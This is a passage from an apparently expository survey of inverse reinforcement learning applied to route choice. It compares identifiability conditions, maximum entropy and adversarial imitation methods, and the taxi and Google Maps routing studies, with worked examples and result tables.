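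They prove that the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert's noise level is known. Some parts of the reward may make no difference in any available environment. No amount of data from those environments can identify these parts, and they can still cause errors in a new environment.

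A deadline can sometimes provide the information that a second environment would. If an agent's reward stays the same over time, its choices with ten steps left and with five steps left provide different information. Cao and colleagues prove that when actions have predictable results, these choices can identify the reward up to a constant. One sufficient condition is that the agent can wait where it starts and has time to reach every state. Without the option to wait, the method can fail. For example, an agent that must move to a neighbouring square of a checkerboard at every step alternates between black and white. Adding 1 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 1 on black ones therefore doesn't affect any of its choices.

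All these results rely on some randomness in the expert's behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an expert who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. If the commuter always took the streets, the learner would know only that V(lake) was below some limit on one map or above it on another.

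### Assuming a simple reward

If no other environment is available, the designer can assume something about the reward itself. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, which are more ambiguous because their values can change at every step. They suggest looking for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, starting a new reward only when the current one can no longer explain the behaviour. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in reasonable computing time.

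They also suggest looking for the smallest number of features that can explain the behaviour, without specifying the features beforehand. This is harder to solve exactly, so they use an approximation. In several grid worlds, both assumptions led to rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. But a driver's real preferences may not be simple. If she avoids the interstate during rush hour and the bridge when it's windy, the simplest reward that fits her recorded trips could easily miss one of the two.

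## Richer features, and what driving data show

A designer can record more about each trip instead of assuming a simple reward. On this view, many path distributions match the feature counts because the designer chose too few features. The remedy is to add features until so few distributions match that it hardly matters how the learner selects one.

The three-route example supports this, since if the learner also records total miles, only the driver's own split between A and B matches the feature counts. One extra feature is also enough to tell the two commuters apart. If the learner counts trips that use both the interstate and the bridge, the first commuter averages 0.2 and the second averages 0.

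Not every added feature helps, though. If every bridge charged the same toll, recording tolls as well as bridges would add nothing. Each feature removes at most one dimension from the set of matching distributions, so it could take 184,755 features to leave a single distribution over the shortest routes across the city's street grid.

### Matching every turn

In a standard decision process, the most detailed features count each action in each state separately, such as each turn at each junction. Matching all these counts means matching the driver's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from a theorem of Syed, Bowling and Schapire that only one policy has a given occupancy measure. That policy, described earlier, chooses each action in proportion to how often the driver takes it in that state. In states she never visits, her policy remains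 unknown.

Matching every turn distinguishes the first two commuters, because one turns onto the bridge from the interstate and the other from the streets. But if the interstate and the streets merge into a single road shortly before the lake, the two commuters have identical turn counts. Both take the interstate on 40% of trips, the streets on 60%, and the bridge on 20%. The only policy that matches these counts takes the bridge 20% of the time whichever road the commuter came from, which is how the third commuter drives. To tell the first two apart, the learner would have to include the earlier road in the state, which adds states and counts to match.

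More features can also make the reward more ambiguous. With only interstate miles and bridges as features, the learner could find just one of the rewards that fit the commuter. With a separate weight for each road, it could find any of them, including the one that makes the lake valuable. The Google Maps model reduces this ambiguity a little by allowing no positive rewards. The lake's value then can't exceed 0.22, so the predicted share of trips on the diverted streets lies between 60% and 100% instead of between 0% and 100%.

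### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon prove that if a learner can assign any reward to any state and action, fitting a maximum causal entropy reward and then planning with it reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints, one for each state and action. A learner that only wants to imitate can therefore skip the reward and match the occupancy measure directly. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

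1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train a classifier D to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not the expert.
3. Adjust the policy slightly to lower the average of log D, which moves it towards actions that look like the expert's.

The best possible classifier is D = ρ(learner) / (ρ(learner) + ρ(expert)), where ρ is how often each takes a given action in a given state. Suppose the choice of route is a single action, and the learner takes A on 95% of trips and C on 5%. D is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) = 0.66 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. This pushes the policy strongly towards B and away from C, even though its interstate miles and bridges already match the driver's.

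With an ideal classifier, the algorithm minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adds up how far the learner and the expert each are from the average of the two. The divergence is 0.45 for the circling mixture, 0.017 for the maximum entropy distribution, and zero only for the driver's own split.

Ho and Ermon tested this method on nine simulated control tasks against two methods that match a limited set of features, one in the style of Abbeel and Ng and the other in the style of Syed and Schapire. Both feature-based methods mostly came close to the expert's performance on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but on a simulated four-legged "ant" they did worse than choosing actions at random. The adversarial method nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks, and it equalled the expert on a simulated humanoid.

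Ho and Ermon used the algorithm's optional entropy term on only one of the nine tasks, where it helped slightly. With features this rich, the method evidently didn't need maximum entropy to do well. But they measured how much reward the learned policies earned, not how closely their behavior matched the experts'. The experts were also policies already trained to earn a high reward, so there was less ambiguity to resolve than with people who vary their routes. The method also needed about as much simulated experience as it took to train the experts.

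### Why exact matching copies noise

Recorded turn counts may not reflect a driver's habits if the sample is small. A commuter who crosses the bridge on 20% of her trips has an 11% chance of not crossing it in ten trips. If that happened, a learner that matched those ten trips exactly would give the crossing zero probability. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment most of the recorded counts are zero, so exact matching would prevent the learner from doing almost anything the expert hadn't happened to do.

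The Pittsburgh taxi data show that too much detail can make predictions worse. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues tested a simple model that predicts a driver's next turn from the turns that earlier drivers made at the same junction on the way to the same area. With the whole map as one area, the model predicted 85.8% of turns correctly. With four million small areas, it predicted only 59.3% correctly, because earlier drivers had rarely passed through the same junction on the way to the same small area.

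The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Ziebart and colleagues warn that with enough features their model could reproduce the training trips exactly and overfit, so they subtract a multiple of each squared weight from the log likelihood. If λ is the multiple, the best weights satisfy

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = 2λθ

The left side used to be zero. Now each feature count misses its target by an amount proportional to the feature's weight, so a large weight requires a large mismatch. A penalty on absolute weights, which Ziebart and colleagues approximate in their maximum entropy paper, instead lets every count miss by up to λ and gives a feature zero weight if the model can match its count to within λ without it.

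In the three-route example, the learner needs a penalty on large weights even with perfect data. Once total miles is a feature, the only distribution that matches the feature counts gives C a probability of exactly zero, which no finite weights can produce. A weight of −0.1 on every mile and an extra 0.04 on interstate miles gives A and B 49.9% each and C 0.2%. Doubling both weights cuts C's share to less than 0.001%, and the fit keeps improving as the weights grow. The penalty stops this growth and leaves C with a small probability.

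Relaxing the match also brings back some of the ambiguity that the extra feature removed. A match with 1% circling averages 10.56 total miles, so a learner that accepts any average within 0.56 miles of the driver's 10 can't rule it out. The learner therefore still needs a selection principle, although it has a much smaller set of distributions to choose from.

### Using unlabelled paths

Recorded paths from other people can also make up for having few demonstrations. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner has a few paths from an expert and many "unsupervised" ones of unknown quality. They fit the maximum entropy model to the expert's paths, but subtract a penalty proportional to

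Σ s(ζ, ζ′) (θ · f(ζ) − θ · f(ζ′))²

The sum runs over all pairs of recorded paths, and s measures how similar two paths are. The penalty discourages weights that give similar paths very different rewards.

They tested this on a simulated four-lane highway with one expert path and 20 unlabelled ones. The expert avoided collisions but kept to the left half of the road, which the true reward didn't require. Over 50 runs, the method averaged fewer collisions and less off-road driving than ordinary maximum entropy when at least 15% of the unlabelled paths came from expert-like behaviour. When none did, it did slightly worse, and adding more paths made it worse still.

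Despite these results, adding unlabelled paths can make the model circle slightly more. Suppose the learner has records of many other drivers on A and B, and none on C. The penalty pulls the rewards of A and B closer together. With only interstate miles and bridges as features, the gap between C's reward and A's is ten times the gap between B's and A's, so C's reward also moves closer to A's and the model circles slightly more. A designer who wants to use the fact that nobody circles would do better to build the paths into the reference distribution described earlier.

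### The taxi drivers

Two studies of the same taxi drivers help to show how much features and selection principles matter in practice. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained on 20% of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict the route from the start and destination:

| Model | Average distance shared with real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
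|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action-based model is the turn-by-turn model that gave path 3 half the trips in the earlier example. When both models predicted their highest-reward route, maximum entropy beat it by 2.2 percentage points, or about 165 of 7,403 trips. Maximum entropy beat margin planning by 6.4 points. Ziebart and colleagues report that its advantages over all the other models are statistically significant.

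The difference in log probability means maximum entropy typically gave the real route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. This comparison may not be entirely fair, because the researchers considered only "reasonably good" paths in training. If they scored the test trips the same way, maximum entropy had fewer paths to spread its probability over.

In the companion study, Ziebart and colleagues used many more features. They gave each road segment its own feature, so that its reward could differ from that of similar roads. They also added accidents, congestion and closures from traffic reports, and let road preferences vary with time of day and day of the week. With this model, 61.0% of predicted routes shared at least 90% of their distance with the real route, and the average overlap was 82.6%.

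That is 8 points better than the first study, but we can't attribute the whole gain to the features, because the companion study trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, about four times as much data. The test trips were probably about as difficult, since predicting the fastest route matched 44.0% of them, compared with 43.1% in the first study.

A separate test of 55,725 turns isolates the effect of context better. Adding traffic reports and times of day, while keeping the same selection principle, raised the share of turns the model predicted correctly from 91.0% to 93.2%, which eliminated about a quarter of the errors.

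### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports a much larger comparison, using 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation. Before training a model for the whole world, the team compared methods in nine cities, including Bekasi and Syracuse. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the recorded route exactly, so the percentages aren't comparable with those for the taxis.

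They tried four kinds of reward. The linear one is a weighted sum of road properties such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. The second feeds the same kind of information into a neural network. The third gives every road segment its own adjustment, which takes 360 million numbers worldwide. The fourth adds the neural network and the adjustments together. For driving, the accuracies were:

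| Reward | Margin | Bayesian | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| Adjustment for each road | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| Neural network and adjustments | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

The "Bayesian" method here finds a single best reward under Ramachandran and Amir's model of choice, the same action-based model as in the taxi study. It performs as well as maximum entropy with linear rewards. With the richest reward, maximum entropy is 0.2 points ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 360,000 routes.

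Changing the features made a bigger difference. For maximum entropy, moving from the linear reward to the richest one added 4.9 points. Switching from margin planning to maximum entropy added 2.8 points with linear rewards and 3.3 with the richest. Margin planning with an adjustment for each road reached 48.5%, which also beat maximum entropy without that adjustment. So the principle matters if the alternative is margin planning, but the choice between the two probabilistic models matters much less than the choice of features.

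Most of the gain came from information about particular roads. The neural network, which combined general properties more flexibly, added only 0.2 points on its own for maximum entropy and nothing for margin planning.

Some of that information is about the map rather than the driver. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. The model learned a large adjustment that cancelled the penalty. The Google team found that the adjustments often highlighted map errors like this one. Correcting these errors improves directions but reveals little about what people value, and a road that doesn't exist yet has no adjustment. Models trained in one region also did worse in others. The features that help most on familiar roads may therefore be the least useful when the road network changes.

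### Accuracy and likelihood

Likelihood tells a less tidy story. The table shows each model's average log loss on the recorded routes, where lower is better:

| Vehicle and reward | Bayesian | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, linear | 3.93 | 4.44 |
| Driving, neural network | 3.62 | 3.73 |
| Driving, adjustment for each road | 26.84 | 26.75 |
| Driving, neural network and adjustments | 2.97 | 2.89 |
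| Two-wheelers, linear | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| Two-wheelers, neural network and adjustments | 2.69 | 2.92 |

Maximum entropy maximises likelihood only within its own model, so another model can fit better. For driving with linear rewards, the Bayesian model typically gave the recorded route about 1.7 times as much probability as maximum entropy did, though their accuracy was the same. Maximum entropy was slightly ahead with the richest reward. For mopeds and scooters, the Bayesian model fitted better even with the richest reward, and its accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 54.9% for maximum entropy.

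This is the reverse of the taxi result, where maximum entropy had the better likelihood with linear costs. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Restricting the model to reasonably good paths may have helped maximum entropy in Pittsburgh by keeping it from assigning probability to loops and long detours.

The adjustments for each road, used without the neural network, raised the accuracy of maximum entropy by 4 points but also raised its log loss from 4.44 to 26.75. The probability of a typical recorded route fell from about 1% to about two in a trillion. The model probably became far too confident. Giving an unusual route almost no probability doesn't lower accuracy if the model would have got that trip wrong anyway, but it can greatly lower the likelihood.

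### The receding-horizon method

The best accuracy in the Google study came from a hybrid called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. It assumes that a driver weighs up all the possible paths for the next H steps, then takes the best route from wherever she is. To fit this model, the learner:

1. finds the reward of the best route to the destination from every road segment, using an ordinary route planner;
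2. applies H rounds of soft value iteration to those values, which brings in the alternatives within the horizon;
3. follows the resulting probabilities for H steps and the best route after that;
4. compares the roads this uses with the roads in the demonstration, and updates the reward.

The hybrid is equivalent to each of the three older methods at a different horizon H, with margin planning at H = 0, the Bayesian model at H = 1, and maximum entropy when H has no limit.

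The horizon affects how trips are divided in the earlier example of three equally good paths, where paths 1 and 2 share a road before splitting. If the split is beyond the horizon, the shared road counts as one route, so it and path 3 each get half the trips. If the split is within the horizon, the shared road counts as two routes and gets two thirds of the trips.

A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The Google team suggest that people may really plan this way, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest. That is plausible, but the gain in accuracy is too small to be much evidence for it. With the richest reward, the hybrid reached 50.3% for driving, 0.23 points above maximum entropy, with a p-value of 0.051. For two-wheelers it beat the Bayesian model by 0.18 points, with a p-value of 0.122. The paper treats both as significant,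 but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. (The test is conservative, because all the methods predict the same trips.)

The improvement over Google's earlier approach is much clearer. Worldwide, the hybrid with the richest reward matched 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. But both the features and the learning method changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which was responsible.

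### What one predicted route can't show

All of these accuracy figures compare the real trip with one predicted route. In the three-route example, this makes very different models look the same:

| Model | Predicted route | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B (the driver) | A or B | 50% | 0.693 |
| Maximum entropy | A | 50% | 0.724 |
| 77% A, 20% B, 3% C | A | 50% | 0.935 |
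| 95% A, 5% C | A | 50% | infinite |

The circling mixture is as accurate as a perfect model of the driver, because its most likely route is A. That may be enough for a navigation app that only has to suggest one route. But we can't use accuracy to judge whether maximum entropy gives the right distribution, which was the original problem.

It also can't show how much accuracy could improve. No single prediction can match more than half of this driver's trips, so 50% is the best possible accuracy. Google's 50% might be close to the limit for real drivers or well below it. To find out, we would need to know how often people with the same start, destination and circumstances take the same route.

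Likelihood depends on the whole distribution, but a single average can hide where a model goes wrong. Both driving studies also removed trips with loops, so their results don't show how well a model predicts loops in real trips.

In a review of the field, Tran and colleagues point out that Google's platform partly selects the routes it records, so those routes may not reveal what the population prefers. When a driver follows the app's directions, the route may reflect the app's recommendation rather than the driver's own preference. Tran and colleagues also note that the evaluation is proprietary. Google can't release the trips without compromising users' privacy, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison with a different score.

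### Newer studies

The Google study is still by far the largest in that review, which covers work up to August 2026, but some smaller studies have used better measures. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) used 24,470 taxi trips in part of Shanghai and compared how often each route appeared in the predictions and in the real data. Between one start and destination, 59 trips followed 12 different routes, so a single predicted route would leave out at least 11 routes.

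Their method is a version of adversarial imitation that also recovers a reward. It scored best on every measure, including similarity of route frequencies and the log probability of real trips. It beat recursive logit, the transport researchers' equivalent of maximum entropy with linear rewards.

The methods in this comparison again differ in both features and principles. The new method's reward could depend on the destination, through features such as the shortest remaining distance and the number of turns left, while recursive logit gave a road the same reward whatever the destination. A neural network trained only to copy each turn, with the destination features included, also beat recursive logit. The differences among the neural methods, which all had those features, were smaller. On trips of fewer than 15 road segments, about 80% of drivers took the shortest path and the models hardly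 differed, so Zhao and Liang left those trips out.

Zhao and Liang also report that the standard version of their method could go round in circles and never arrive, while the version with destination features generally made progress towards the destination. In this case, at least, better features did more to prevent circling than the choice of learning method.

*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* takes richer features further. Its neural network estimates a weight for each road based on the driver, the trip and the traffic, and a planner then finds the route with the lowest total weight. The paper reports that this reproduces real routes better than existing route choice models. But many sets of weights lead to the same route, so even this model can't determine the weights from the trips alone. It uses another selection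 principle, a penalty that keeps the weights close to average travel times.

None of these studies tests its model on how drivers responded to a real change in the network. Zhao and Liang removed a road from their map and showed that the predicted routes changed, but they had no data on how drivers would actually respond. Tran and colleagues likewise find little evidence from actual interventions in the field. Data on the same drivers before and after a road closure would be a much harder test of a learned reward than more trips on the old map.
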